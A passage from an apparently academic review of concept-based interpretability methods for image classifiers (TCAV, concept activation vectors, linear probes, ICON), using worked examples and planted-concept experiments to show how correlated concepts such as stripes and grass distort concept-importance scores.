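Scaled to length one, this vector is (0.91, 0.41), and S rises to 1.82. The "grass" vector now responds mostly to stripes, because in these pictures stripes are a more reliable sign of grass than the grass feature is. Relying on stripes is sensible for a classifier that only has to sort the pictures, but it makes the vector a seriously flawed representation of grass.

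The fitted boundary can rely on another feature even when the concept's own feature sorts every picture correctly. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove this for max-margin classifiers. They consider the pictures closest to the best boundary that uses only the concept's own features. If another feature also separates those pictures, the classifier will give that feature some weight, as an example with four pictures can show.

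| Picture | s | g |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grass with stripes | 1 | 0.6 |
| Grass without stripes | 0 | 1 |
| No grass, no stripes | 0 | 0.4 |
| No grass, with stripes | 1 | 0 |

A boundary at g = 0.5 sorts all four correctly, but the nearest pictures on either side are only 0.2 apart in g. One of these two has stripes and the other doesn't, so tilting the boundary towards stripes widens the gap to 0.56. The max-margin vector is (0.37, 0.93), S is 0.74 and grass again scores 1.0, even though stripes are equally common in both piles. Subtracting the averages would give a vector with no stripes component.

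Kumar and colleagues studied text classifiers, but their proof concerns features in general. It assumes that the layer keeps the concept and the other features in separate coordinates. This separation should make a clean vector easier to find, so the result is more worrying for image networks.

### How the counterexamples shape the vector

In an earlier paper, Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Activation Vectors*, treat both piles of pictures as random samples and work out what the vector will be on average. For the difference-of-means recipe, the answer is

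average vector = μ(concept) − μ(counterexamples),

where μ is the true average of the activations for each kind of picture. The scatter around this average is the covariance of each kind divided by the number of pictures of that kind, with the two parts added together. They also show that FastCAV points in the same direction as the plain difference of means. So, very nearly, does ridge regression with balanced piles and a heavy penalty (it is a way of fitting a linear rule that discourages large weights).

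The counterexamples therefore influence the vector as much as the concept pictures do. Schnoor and colleagues call the choice of counterexamples "rather arbitrary" and say that earlier researchers had largely overlooked it. Suppose the analyst in the stripes-and-grass example keeps the grass pictures but uses striped fabrics as counterexamples. The fabrics' average is (1, 0), so the grass vector becomes (−0.1, 1) before scaling and S is −0.20. The TCAV score drops from 1.0 to 0.

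Using more pictures does not correct this, because it reduces the scatter without moving the average. Wenkmann and Garreau reach a similar result for logistic regression, a common way of fitting the boundary. They show that if the concept pictures stay fixed and the number of random photographs grows without limit, the vector settles on a single direction. Among other things, they assume that the random photographs surround the average concept picture in every direction. But the direction the vector settles on depends on the concept pictures and on the source of the random photographs. If stripes are more common in one than in the other, that direction can contain stripes too, and the analyst will get the same misleading vector every time. Wenkmann and Garreau draw conclusions only about stability, noting that there is seldom a known right answer to compare with.

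### Remedies and what each one assumes

The most direct remedy is to make stripes equally common in both piles. The analyst can do this without discarding any grass pictures, by adding striped pictures without grass to the counterexamples until 90% of them are striped. The averages are then (0.9, 1) and (0.9, 0), and their difference is exactly (0, 1). This requires the analyst to suspect stripes, to have labels for them and to do the same for every other concept that accompanies grass. As the four pictures above show, balancing removes the effect of stripes from the difference of means, but stripes can still affect a fitted boundary.

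Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, recommend taking all the pictures from one class, a form of balancing that needs fewer labels. Zebras with grass average (1, 1) and zebras without grass average (1, 0), so the stripes cancel. This assumes that both groups represent the class equally well. If the zebras without grass are mostly in zoos, fences and concrete will enter the vector instead. The method also can't be used for a concept that nearly every picture in the class has, such as "striped".

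**Building the vector from covariance.** Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, propose Pattern-CAV, which measures how each activation varies with the concept label t (for example, 1 for grass and −1 for no grass):

v = cov(a, t) / var(t).

A boundary's weights are chosen to separate the piles, so they also depend on variation that makes the piles harder to separate. Suppose stripes are equally common in both piles, but high-contrast photographs raise both the stripe and grass features, so that each has a variance of 1 within the piles and their covariance is 0.5. The linear discriminant is then (−0.45, 0.89). It subtracts some of the stripe feature to cancel the effect of contrast, so S is −0.89 and grass appears to count against zebra. The covariance formula gives (0, 1), so S is zero.

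Pahde and colleagues compared their vectors with the weights of a fitted boundary in three collections with artificial or controlled concepts. Their vectors were closer to the true direction at every convolutional layer of the network they tested, though the boundary separated the pictures better. With two-valued labels, however, Pattern-CAV is the difference of means. In the 90% case it gives (0.8, 1) and a score of 1.0 for grass, which is the error this example began with. The method removes the influence of variation unrelated to the concept label, but stripes are related to the label here, so their influence remains. Pahde and colleagues leave correlated concepts to future work.

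**Conditioning on the other concepts.** An analyst can also compare pictures that differ only in grass. Regressing the zebra logit on grass alone gives a coefficient of 1.6. Adding stripes to the regression gives the true effects, 2 for stripes and 0 for grass. In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) argue that concept vectors and probes mislead because they examine each concept separately. Their method divides up the variation in a layer's activations and gives each concept the share it explains after accounting for the other concepts and the class.

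Conditioning works only for concepts on the list, and only if some pictures show one concept without the other. If every grass picture had stripes and no other picture did, no regression could determine whether the network uses stripes, grass or both. When concepts overlap, the result also depends on the rule for dividing what they share. Rane and colleagues assign the shared part to the strongest contributor. This prevents many false alarms, but a network that relied heavily on stripes and slightly on grass might appear to use only stripes.

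**Using the class label as an instrument.** Bahadori and Heckerman (2020), in *Debiasing Concept-Based Explanations with Causal Analysis*, adapt a technique for cases in which a hidden factor influences two things at once and makes them look related. An instrument is a variable that is related to one of them but independent of the hidden factor. Their instrument is the class label y. They assume that a picture's concept label c has one part that comes from the class and another that comes from a hidden factor u, such as the lighting:

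c = f(y) + h(u) + noise.

If the hidden factor u and the noise are independent of the class, averaging c within each class makes their contributions the same for every class, so the averages differ only in the part that comes from the class. The first stage therefore replaces each picture's concept label with the average for its class. If 80% of zebra photographs contain grass, every zebra photograph gets the value 0.8. The second stage learns to predict these averages from the image. Bahadori and Heckerman developed the method for concept bottleneck models but suggest using the new values in TCAV as well. In their simulated data, a larger sample did not remove the error from the hidden factor, but their procedure reduced it.

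This could help if lighting affected both the pictures and the concept labels and was unrelated to the class. It does not help with stripes and grass, because stripes depend on the class. With only two classes, say zebra and fire engine, any concept has just two averages, one for each class. A vector fitted to them will use stripes to separate zebras from fire engines, whatever the concept is called. Delzer and Bender advise almost the opposite, which is to hold the class fixed and use the variation within it. Which approach is better depends on where the unwanted concept comes from, and the analyst cannot learn that from the score.

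### A correlated score as a hypothesis

Defenders of TCAV can reply that a score can be useful without proving a causal effect. Kim and colleagues describe concept vectors as a way to "explore hypotheses". The test takes little effort, and if grass accompanies zebras in the training photographs, the network may well have learned to use it. A high score for grass would then be a good reason to edit the grass out of some photographs and see how the network's output changes. This reply seems right to me for high scores.

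A correlated concept can also hide a real effect, which makes low scores less useful. Suppose the zebra logit is 2s + 0.5g, so grass matters a little. The analyst's grass pictures show lawns, 10% of them with stripes, and the counterexamples show rooms, 40% of them with striped fabrics. The vector is (−0.3, 1) before scaling, S is about −0.1 and grass scores 0. An analyst who followed up only the high scores would never test grass.

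Acting on an untested hypothesis is also risky. People often try to stop a network from using a concept by removing the concept's direction from the activations. Kumar and colleagues prove that if this direction is mixed with other features, removing it can make a classifier depend on a concept that it previously did not use. In the 90% case, removing the direction (0.62, 0.78) changes the zebra logit from 2s to about 1.22s − 0.98g, so grass, which had no effect on the original logit, now lowers it.

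## Experiments with planted concepts and a known right answer

The network in the stripes-and-grass examples consists of two numbers and a formula, so anyone can see that grass has no effect on its zebra logit. Nobody can read this off a network trained on photographs, and Kim and colleagues had nothing to check their zebra scores against. Researchers get around this by planting a concept. They add a caption, a colour or a fake instrument to the training images, decide how often it accompanies each class, and find out independently how much the trained network depends on it. Then they run the concept test and compare the two. (Others have planted tags in X-rays to see whether people notice them, which is a question about the people.)

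The comparison is only as reliable as the independent check of how much the network uses the planted concept. Ideally, the researcher changes only the planted concept in each test image and records how the output changes, which measures the concept's causal effect directly. Some researchers instead infer the right answer from the network's accuracy or training history, which is less certain.

### Captions on zebras, cabs and cucumbers

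Kim and colleagues also tested TCAV on the captioned pictures from their saliency-map experiment, which showed zebras, cabs and cucumbers. The noise level was the chance that a picture's caption was a random word, such as "rabbit", instead of the name of its class. The researchers trained four networks at different noise levels, from 0%, where a network could get every training picture right from the caption alone, to 100%, where the caption was useless.

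To find out whether each network had learned to use the picture or the caption, they tested it on pictures without captions. If accuracy stayed high, the network must have been relying on the picture. They then fitted an image concept vector to pictures of the class, and a caption concept vector to pictures in which they had randomly shuffled every pixel outside the caption, so that the word "cab", for example, appeared on coloured noise.

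For cabs, all four networks relied more on the picture than on the caption, even the one trained on captions that were never wrong, and the TCAV score for the image concept was high. For cucumbers, networks trained on noisier captions were better at recognising cucumbers without captions, and their scores for the image concept were higher. Kim and colleagues conclude that TCAV closely matched the truth. They show the match in charts but do not quantify it.

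"Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution" calls its ground truth approximate, for good reason. High accuracy without captions shows that the network can classify from the picture alone, but a caption could still influence the logit when there is one. A drop in accuracy could mean that the network relied on the caption, or only that a picture without one is unfamiliar, because all the training pictures had captions. Swapping "cab" for "cucumber" on the same photograph would have measured the caption's effect directly.

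### Red and green bars

Goyal and colleagues made that kind of swap. Each of their images shows a single red or green bar, and the class is whether the bar is horizontal or vertical. A program draws the images, so the researchers could change the colour of every test bar, keep its position and width, and record the change in the classifier's output. The average change is the causal effect of colour, which can be at most 1 here.

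When each colour was equally common among horizontal and vertical bars, the network ignored colour and TCAV correctly gave it no importance. In a second test, 90% of the horizontal bars were red, but only 10% of the vertical ones. With enough training data, the network still ignored colour and made the same prediction for a bar in either colour, but TCAV gave colour a score of 1.0.

If the classes are the same size, these proportions match those in the stripes-and-grass example, and the colour vector may have picked up orientation just as the grass vector picked up stripes. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the correlation probably misled TCAV. They don't describe the pictures used to build the colour vector, which would have to share the training set's bias for this explanation to hold.

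They trained further networks on other mixtures:

| Red among horizontal bars | Red among vertical bars | Causal effect of colour | TCAV score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 40% | 0.00 | 0.76 |
| 90% | 10% | 0 | 1.0 |
| 98% | 2% | 0.47 | 0.96 |
| 99% | 50% | 0.39 | 0.96 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 |

The score doesn't distinguish networks that depend on colour from those that don't. Colour scored higher in the 90/10 network, where it had no effect, than in the 98/2 network, where repainting the bar changed the output by almost half the maximum.

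Comparing average outputs is no better. In the 60/40 case, the average outputs for red and green bars differed by 0.21, but a perfect classifier that ignored colour would produce almost the same difference (0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2).

TCAV did better in a related experiment. Goyal and colleagues coloured handwritten digits so that each digit had a typical colour, then weakened the link in steps. The average causal effect of colour fell from 0.094 to 0.058, and their TCAV measure fell from 0.160 to 0.117. The TCAV measure was about twice the true effect throughout, but ranking the networks by it would have put them in roughly the right order.

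The networks in the bar experiment had only three layers. Goyal and colleagues report no significance tests, though such tests would probably not have removed the error.

### When only triangles are red

Nicolson and colleagues built Elements, a collection of computer-drawn pictures, each with four objects. In the simple version, an object has one of three colours, four shapes and three textures. Every combination of two or three of these properties is a class, which gives 69 classes, such as "red squares" and "striped triangles". A picture can belong to several classes. The team trained a network with six convolutional layers on each of three versions of the collection, and compared the vectors for "red" and "triangle" using cosine similarity.

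| Rule for red objects and triangles | Similarity of the "red" and "triangle" vectors |
| --- | --- |
| Every combination is equally likely | Not positive |
| Only triangles can be red, but triangles can also be green or blue | Small and positive |
| All red objects are triangles and all triangles are red | Close to that of two vectors for the same concept |

The vectors for different colours often had negative similarity, so a step towards "red" was also a step away from "blue" and "green". A score for red could therefore partly reflect how the network responds to green.

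In the first version, only "stripes" and "triangle" scored high in several layers for the class "striped triangles", as they should. In the second version, "red" scored high too, although the class has nothing to do with colour. Of the 5,000 test pictures, 2,374 contained striped triangles, and the network identified all of them. Nicolson and colleagues conclude that the network probably did not use red, and that the overlap between the two vectors had produced a misleading score.

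This is weaker evidence than repainting a bar. The network's perfect accuracy shows that it doesn't need red, since it also recognised green and blue striped triangles, but red may still have raised the logit. Every red object in this version is a triangle, so a network could treat red as extra evidence for a triangle and never make a mistake. The high score for red would then be correct. Testing the network on a striped red square would help to show whether red raises the logit, but Nicolson and colleagues don't report such a test.

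Each "red" concept picture contains four red objects in shapes that the collection allows, so in the second version all four are triangles. A vector fitted to these pictures is likely to respond to triangles, and "red" would then score high whether or not the network uses colour.

Nicolson and colleagues also had a clear success with Elements. They defined classes by position, such as "striped triangles on the left", and fitted separate vectors for stripes on the left and stripes on the right. For this class, "stripes on the left" scored high, while "stripes on the right" often scored no differently from random vectors.

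The scores for another class, "solid red squares", depended on the layer. "Cross" had a significant positive influence in one layer and a significant negative influence in the next. A cross is never evidence of a square, so the positive score must be misleading if the network uses shape correctly. With photographs, an analyst would often be unable to tell which layer's score was misleading.

### Dividing up a layer's variance

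ICON, the method that Rane and colleagues introduced in August 2026 to avoid errors of this kind, counts the class label as one more concept and reports shares of a layer's variance that add up to one:

share of concept 1 + … + share of concept q + share of the class label + unexplained share = 1.

The calculation has two stages. The first, partial least squares, finds a weighted sum of the concepts and a weighted sum of the activations that vary together as strongly as possible. ICON subtracts what this pair accounts for and repeats the search on what remains, stopping when a new pair would add less than 1% of the total squared covariance.

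Then it divides each pair's explained variance among the concepts. It ranks the concepts by their weight in the pair and adds them to a regression one at a time. The top concept gets credit for all the variance it can explain, and each later concept gets credit only for the additional variance it explains.

Suppose a layer has a single activation that equals the stripe feature, and grass has a correlation of 0.8 with stripes. On its own, grass would explain 0.8² = 64% of the activation's variance. ICON enters stripes first, and because they explain all of the variance, it attributes none to grass.

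The simulation uses ToyBrains, a program that draws small images of shapes and generates 100 concepts. Only 15 of the concepts affect the images. Two of those also affect the class, so the network can use them as shortcuts. The other 13 are visible but irrelevant to the class. The remaining 85 concepts do not affect the images, so the network cannot respond to them and their true importance is zero. Sixty of these 85 are correlated with one of the 15 visible concepts, at a strength of 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6.

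Rane and colleagues trained 90 networks and gave each method 500 images and 30 of the concepts. They defined a concept's true importance as the share of a layer's variance that results from setting that concept in the drawing program. As the correlation rose from 0 to 0.6, the importance that a linear probe assigned to concepts with no true importance grew by a factor of 8 to 12, compared with at most 1.2 for ICON.

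If a layer encodes a visible concept perfectly, a probe can also predict anything correlated with that concept. For a continuous concept whose correlation with the visible one is r, the probe can explain at least r² of the variance, which is 4% when r is 0.2 and 36% when r is 0.6.

Rane and colleagues compared all the methods using a measure of total error that runs from 0 (perfect) to 1. In the two internal layers they examined, ICON's error was 0.34 and 0.22, compared with 0.52 and 0.39 for the best alternative in each. At the final logit, a standard regression measure that counts only what each concept adds after all the others did slightly better than ICON (0.14 against 0.15).

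The comparison favours ICON somewhat because the true answer is a share of variance, which is what ICON reports, while probes and TCAV measure other things. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that part of the error for probes and TCAV comes from this difference in scale.

A concept can account for much of a layer's variance yet contribute little to the prediction. The 13 concepts that were visible but irrelevant to the class made up 72 to 84% of the true importance in the earlier of the two internal layers, but only 1 to 2% at the logit. An analyst who examined only the earlier layer would correctly describe what it encodes but have a poor basis for explaining the prediction. Rane and colleagues therefore advise following each concept through several layers to the output.

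### A microscope lens the network never saw

Rane and colleagues also planted artefacts in real photographs of skin conditions. They removed the 795 images that already showed a microscope lens, which left 24,536. They then made ten versions of the dataset, with an artificial lens inserted into between 0 and 90% of the melanoma images, and trained a VGG-16, an older type of image network, on each version.

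The more often the lens accompanied melanoma, the more the network relied on it. At 10%, accuracy averaged over the classes was 0.2 percentage points higher with the lenses than without them, and at 90% it was 7.0 points higher. ICON's figure for the lens at the final logits rose from about 0 to 43%. This figure is a percentage of only what the listed concepts and classes explain.

Rane and colleagues tested for false positives on the clean network, whose training images contained no lenses. They used nine image collections in which the correlation between the lens and melanoma ranged from 0.30 to 0.94. ICON's figure for the lens stayed below 1% in the last two layers for all nine collections. The linear probe's figure rose with the correlation and reached 12%. When most pictures with a lens show melanoma, a probe can predict the lens from the network's response to melanoma.

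Scores based on concept vectors were also wrong, and less predictable. Rane and colleagues planted a timestamp, which none of the networks had seen in training, and varied how often it appeared together with the lens. For a network that did rely on the lens, ICON's score again stayed below 1%, while TCAV's score with a fitted boundary ranged from 0.5% to 11% across collections. With a difference-of-means vector, TCAV's score was steadier but still wrong, at about 9%.

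The right answer in these tests is an assumption. Rane and colleagues set it to zero because the network had never seen the artefact in training. The network therefore couldn't have learned the artefact as a shortcut, but an unfamiliar object can still raise or lower a logit. They had each image with and without the lens, so they could have checked for this by comparing the clean network's outputs on the two versions, but they don't report doing so.

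### Two concepts that both matter

ICON's way of dividing shared variance works well when the network uses only one of two correlated concepts, but it is less suitable when the network uses both. For example, a layer might have a single activation that depends on stripes s and grass g, each with a variance of 1 and again with a correlation of 0.8. The table leaves out the class label and compares ICON's shares with those that would result from varying stripes and grass independently.

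| Activation | ICON: stripes | ICON: grass | Varied independently: stripes | Varied independently: grass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| s + 0.9g | 91% | 9% | 55% | 45% |
| 0.9s + g | 9% | 91% | 45% | 55% |

The two networks are almost the same, but ICON's shares would lead an analyst to opposite conclusions about them. The analyst would not conclude from either set of shares that stripes and grass matter about equally.

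The published simulation could not reveal this problem, because the concepts that affect the ToyBrains images are independent of one another. The correlated concepts in the pool have no effect of their own, so giving the shared part to the stronger concept is always right. The same is true of the timestamp. Rane and colleagues present the rule as a screening convention chosen to reduce false positives, a reasonable aim when an analyst starts with 30 or 100 candidates. ICON also records the weights from its first stage. In the table's example, the first-stage weights for stripes and grass are nearly equal, so an analyst who looked at them would know not to dismiss grass.

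The class label can cause the same problem. If a shortcut appears in nearly every melanoma image and almost nowhere else, it shares most of its variance with the label, and ICON may attribute all of that shared variance to the label. The network would then seem to recognise melanoma itself. In the networks that used the lens, Rane and colleagues measured it only on images where its correlation with melanoma was 0.30, so their results don't show how ICON would handle a much stronger correlation.

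ICON also assumes that activations vary linearly with each concept. Suppose photographs are equally often too dark (−1), well exposed (0) and too bright (1), and an activation equals 1 for a badly exposed picture and 0 for a well-exposed one. Exposure determines the activation completely, but their covariance is zero, so ICON reports all the variance as unexplained. TCAV and linear probes have similar difficulties, and they do not report an unexplained share that might warn the analyst.

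In the skin networks, the unexplained share was about 80% or more in every hidden layer. Some of it may come from concepts missing from the list and some from concepts encoded non-linearly. ICON cannot yet separate the two.

### Why the captions gave the right answer

The caption in the caption experiment was also a correlated concept. When the captions had no noise, they named the class in every training picture, yet TCAV correctly showed that the network relied more on the cab than on the word. This is probably because the caption pictures had shuffled pixels behind the caption and contained no cab, so the linear classifier had little chance to mix the two. By contrast, every picture of "red" in the second version of Elements also showed triangles, and the lens in the skin images usually appeared with melanoma.

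Kim and colleagues did not try using ordinary cab photographs with captions as their caption pictures. If they had, the vector would probably have represented cabs a good deal as well as captions. Their experiment also set TCAV an easier task than the experiment with the bars did. TCAV had to find which of two concepts mattered more to a network that had to use at least one of them, whereas the bars tested whether a concept with no effect would get a low score.

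This is moderately good news for the zebra test. Striped fabrics and walls contain no manes, hooves or savanna, so they resemble the shuffled captions more than the red triangles. The pictures for "grass" could come from lawns and football pitches instead of safaris. These pictures have their own incidental features, such as folds in the fabric or white lines on the pitch, but those matter less if they are unrelated to the class. The counterexamples need to be chosen with the same care.

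### From drawn shapes to photographs

The failures in these experiments apply to photographs more readily than the successes. A single network that doesn't use colour, even though colour scores 1.0, refutes the claim that a high score proves the network uses a concept, and the claim is no safer for photographs. A correct score on captioned cabs doesn't show that scores are reliable for photographs, because Kim and colleagues could remove everything but the caption from their concept pictures, which nobody can do for "savanna" or "looks like a horse".

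In an experiment closer to ordinary images, Goyal and colleagues pasted a cut-out object onto photographs of bathrooms and showers and trained a ResNet-50 to tell the two apart. When the object appeared in 60% of the bathrooms and 40% of the showers, its causal effect was 0.13 and its TCAV score was 0.72. At 95% and 5%, the effect was 0.60 and the score was 0.99. TCAV ranked the two cases correctly, but a score of 0.72 for such a small effect could easily mislead an analyst.

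Goyal and colleagues chose bathrooms and showers because they are easily confused. When the classes were easier to tell apart, the networks tended not to use the planted object. Whether a network learns a planted shortcut therefore depends on how hard the real task is, and a zebra is fairly easy to recognise even without the grass.

The object also had the same size and position every time, which makes it simple to add or remove. Stripes are much harder to remove because they follow the curve of a zebra's body and change with the light. Computer-drawn properties are also unusually tidy. Nicolson and colleagues found that the negative similarities between colours weakened when they used six colours instead of three, and they doubt that such neat groupings would appear in photographs.

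None of these experiments can show how often published scores for photographs are wrong, because the researchers chose the correlations themselves and often chose strong ones. Nobody has measured how strongly grass and stripes are correlated in the pictures used to compute a typical concept vector.

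## The same concept defined by different photographs

Analysts who use different pictures of grass or stripes may get different answers about the same network. With ordinary photographs, nobody knows the right answer in advance, but researchers can keep the network fixed, vary the pictures, the layer or the random draw, and measure how much the result changes. The result is unreliable if it changes a lot, though it may be wrong even if it doesn't.

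### One scene classifier, two collections

Ramaswamy and colleagues explained a ResNet-18 that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene twice, once with pictures from ADE20k (19,733 images) and once with pictures from Pascal (10,103). Both collections belong to Broden and have labels for objects and their parts, so an analyst could reasonably have picked either.

Their simplest explanation is a weighted sum. For each scene they fitted a logistic regression that predicts the classifier's output from the objects that people had marked in the picture, with a penalty that pushes most of the weights to zero. These are the objects with the largest weights for four of the scenes:

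| Scene | With ADE20k | With Pascal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hockey arena | grandstand, goal, ice rink, scoreboard | plaything, road |
| Corn field | field, plant, sky, streetlight | tyre, sky, dog, water, signboard |
| Legislative chamber | seat, chair, pedestal, flag, witness stand | microphone, book, paper |
| Bedroom | bed, cup, tapestry, lamp, blind | bed, frame, wood, sofa, bedclothes |

The collections differ in what they show. Dogs appear in 12.0% of the Pascal pictures but only 0.5% of the ADE20k ones, and Pascal's bedroom pictures tend to show a person or an animal asleep on a bed, with little of the room in view.

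The ADE20k explanation of the hockey arena sounds far more sensible, which is only weak evidence for it because a network can rely on things that make no sense to people. A better reason to prefer ADE20k comes from a test by Ramaswamy and colleagues, who reset the classifier's last layer and retrained it on each collection to reproduce the original classifier's labels. It succeeded on 75.7% of the ADE20k pictures and 63.7% of the Pascal ones. The retrained layer could use everything the network had computed about a picture, so a list of labelled objects could hardly do better. ADE20k therefore seems closer to the photographs the classifier learned from, although the retrained layer still failed to reproduce about a quarter of its labels. An analyst can run the same check on any collection without labelling any concepts.

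Ramaswamy and colleagues also used NetDissect, which names individual units (neurons) in a layer. It marks the regions of each image where a neuron responds strongly, then picks the object whose outline fits those regions best. The score is the area of overlap divided by the combined area, and a neuron gets a name if its score exceeds 0.04. In this classifier, 123 neurons got a name from both collections. The main text reports that 60 of them got very different names, while the appendix gives 69 and lists them. Neuron 239, for instance, is named "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. Other pairs on the list are more closely related, such as "car" and "bus" or "sea" and "boat".

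Perhaps neuron 239 responds to both pool tables and horses, so each name is half right. To test this, Ramaswamy and colleagues computed the scores for both names in both collections, and found that only 7 of the 69 neurons had both scores above the threshold. But neuron 239's score of zero for "pool table" in Pascal doesn't show that it ignores pool tables, because it would also score zero if nobody had labelled any there. Some of these neurons may well respond to two kinds of object, with each collection showing only one of them.

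The comparison closest to TCAV concerns 32 concepts, such as "sofa" and "ceiling", each with one vector fitted on ADE20k pictures and another on Pascal pictures, at the last layer before the class scores. Both sets of vectors sorted new pictures from their own collection well. Given one picture with the concept and one without, they ranked the right one higher 92.0% of the time on average for ADE20k and 88.1% for Pascal. But the two vectors for the same concept were barely similar, with a mean cosine similarity of 0.087 and a median of 0.078 (the paper's text gives the median as the average). "Ceiling" had the highest similarity, at 0.267, and "rock", "plate" and "sofa" were slightly below zero. Two random directions in a layer of this size (512 activations) typically have a similarity about 0.04 above or below zero, so the ADE20k vector for "sofa" is no closer to the Pascal one than a random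 vector would be.

The change of collection may not account for all of this. In Schmalwasser and colleagues' tests on other networks, changing only the random photographs changed a vector's direction considerably. Comparing vectors from two halves of ADE20k would have separated the two effects, but Ramaswamy and colleagues don't report that comparison.

Different vectors can give the same TCAV score. If the gradient is (1, 1), the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles, but S is 1 for both. Ramaswamy and colleagues compared the vectors, not the scores. Their result is good evidence that "sofa" means something different in the two collections, but it doesn't show how often an analyst would reach opposite conclusions about a class from the two collections.

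### Are toilets too hard to learn to explain a bathroom?

Ramaswamy and colleagues advise using only easily learned concepts because average precision was much lower for concepts than for scenes or bird species. Average precision is high when pictures with the concept rank above the others. After an adjustment that treated all concepts and scenes as equally rare, the median was 7.6% for Broden's concepts and 37.5% for the scenes. The gap was wider for the bird collection CUB, with 2.3% for attributes such as wing colour and 65.9% for the species.

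For each of ten randomly chosen scenes, at least one of the five concepts with the most weight in the explanation was harder to recognise than the scene itself. For both bathroom and kitchen, all five were harder, though not always by much. For example, bathrooms scored 43.3%, toilets 39.9% and screen doors 9.6%.

Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that learnability is a necessary condition for a correct explanation.

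A classifier may combine toilets with many other weak signs of a bathroom, even if the figure for toilets is low. Suppose a network has eleven independent clues to a bathroom, each right only 70% of the time. A majority vote among them is right 92% of the time, so bathrooms would be much easier to recognise than any of the clues, though every clue contributes. The low figure does make it unlikely that the classifier relies on toilets alone.

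The measurements also favour the scenes. The classifier learned scenes by adjusting all its layers to a very large collection of photographs, whereas each concept was learned by a linear probe on top of a finished network. A concept needed barely more than ten pictures to be included in the comparison, and a probe trained on eleven pictures of screen doors will probably be poor whatever the network represents. Switching to a network trained on scenes made no significant difference, so the choice of network is not the main problem. A fairer comparison would fit linear probes to the scenes too, with equally few pictures.

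Low learnability is thus a reason to doubt an explanation, especially one that relies mostly on a single hard-to-learn concept. "Striped" is easy to learn, so this objection doesn't apply to the zebra test. But high accuracy on an easily learned concept may come from something else in the pictures.

### A car vector made without cars

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues showed how large that problem can be with second probes, which were trained without any pictures of an object but sorted pictures of it almost as well as ordinary probes did. For cars, each probe was trained on 50 positive and 50 negative pictures from Broden. The second probe's positive examples were all car-free pictures that the first probe had misclassified as containing cars.

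The car probe wrongly accepted pictures of roads and buildings, the building probe seemed to rely on the sky, and the dog probe accepted other animals.

The two vectors for an object had an average similarity of 0.62, higher than the 0.535 between the closest pair of different objects, "countertop" and "toilet". At a similarity of 0.62, 38% (0.62²) of the car vector's squared length lies along the car-free direction. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues subtracted that component from the car vector and generated images to match the remainder. Roads and vegetation were much less prominent in these images.

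Analysts usually test a probe on pictures that weren't used to train it, but this test can't reveal the problem if the pictures come from the same collection. Suppose 80% of the horse pictures in a collection show a pasture, compared with 20% of the others. A probe that detects pastures rather than horses will be right 80% of the time on a balanced test. It will be equally accurate on new pictures from the collection, because they contain pastures in the same proportions. The problem would show up only on pictures where horses and pastures don't appear together, such as pictures of horses on a beach.

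Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues make such pictures by replacing everything around the object with a random photograph that doesn't contain the concept. They call a probe's accuracy on these images its hard accuracy. Their second measure, the segmentation score, is the share of a probe's positive evidence that falls inside the object's outline. The table gives both measures for several kinds of vector, averaged over the objects.

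| How they made the vector | Ordinary accuracy | Hard accuracy | Evidence inside the outline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fitted boundary | 82.9% | 55.1% | 16.1% |
| Difference of means | 80.4% | 53.5% | 14.3% |
| Fitted to object outlines | 63.3% | 59.0% | 23.1% |
| Fitted boundary, same weights at every position | 84.8% | 57.1% | 18.6% |
| Fitted to object outlines, same weights at every position | 72.8% | 60.7% | 22.5% |

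Guessing would give 50% accuracy, so the two usual kinds of vector keep very little of their advantage over guessing when the backgrounds change. An analyst who chose a method by ordinary accuracy would pick a fitted boundary and miss the vectors that work best on new backgrounds. Using the same weights at every position helps a little and requires nothing extra.

It is more certain that there is a drop than how large it is, because an object pasted onto an unrelated photograph looks odd, and this may cause some of the errors. The segmentation score has a similar weakness. Each position in a late layer covers a large part of the picture, so evidence that appears to lie outside the object's outline may partly come from the object.

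A third measure, robustness, seems to me much less useful. It records how far the activations move along the vector when the image is flipped, turned grey, overlaid with noise or given a new background. If Δ is the change in the activations, the measure is

R = 1 − average of |v · Δ| / ‖Δ‖,

where ‖Δ‖ is the length of the change and 1 is a perfect score. For new backgrounds, the fitted boundary scores 0.938 and the vector fitted to outlines 0.990. But in a layer with about 100,000 activations, a random direction would score about 0.997, because it is nearly at right angles to any change. A meaningless vector would beat both.

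All 148 concepts were objects. A picture of striped wallpaper has no background to replace, so these figures don't show how pure a vector for "striped" is.

Impure vectors can still represent the concept. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues computed TCAV scores for "dog" on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, measuring the slopes on pictures of dogs instead of pictures of each class. With every kind of vector, a step towards "dog" raised the output for dog breeds about 70% of the time, while most other classes stayed close to 50%. Related animals such as primates had smaller peaks. At several other late layers, however, the dog breeds did not stand out.

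### Stripes on tigers, leopards and lions

The results for "striped" are similar. In the ResNet-50 that Nicolson and colleagues tested, only layer4.1 linked stripes to the tiger and leopard classes, although the earlier layers encoded stripes just as well.

One reason is that a fixed step at one layer doesn't remain a fixed step at the next. Many networks contain an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. Adding 1 to an activation of 2 raises the operation's output from 2 to 3, but adding 1 to an activation of −3 leaves the output at zero. The same step therefore affects different pictures differently, and no single vector at the later layer can match it.

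Nicolson and colleagues prove more generally that steps along two fixed vectors at different layers can have the same effect on every input only if the part of the network between those layers is the sum of a linear function and a function that repeats at exactly the interval of the first step. A trained network is very unlikely to have that form. They also searched for the vector that best matched the "striped" vector from the layer before, but could not remove the mismatch. The ordinary "striped" vectors from the two layers still matched better than random ones.

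They suspect that the vectors stand for different components of the same concept, in which case the results from different layers may be consistent. "Striped" might mean alternating light and dark bands at an early layer and something more like a patterned coat at layer4.1, which would explain the leopard. An analyst who reported the layer4.1 score as a finding about stripes would then be describing it wrongly.

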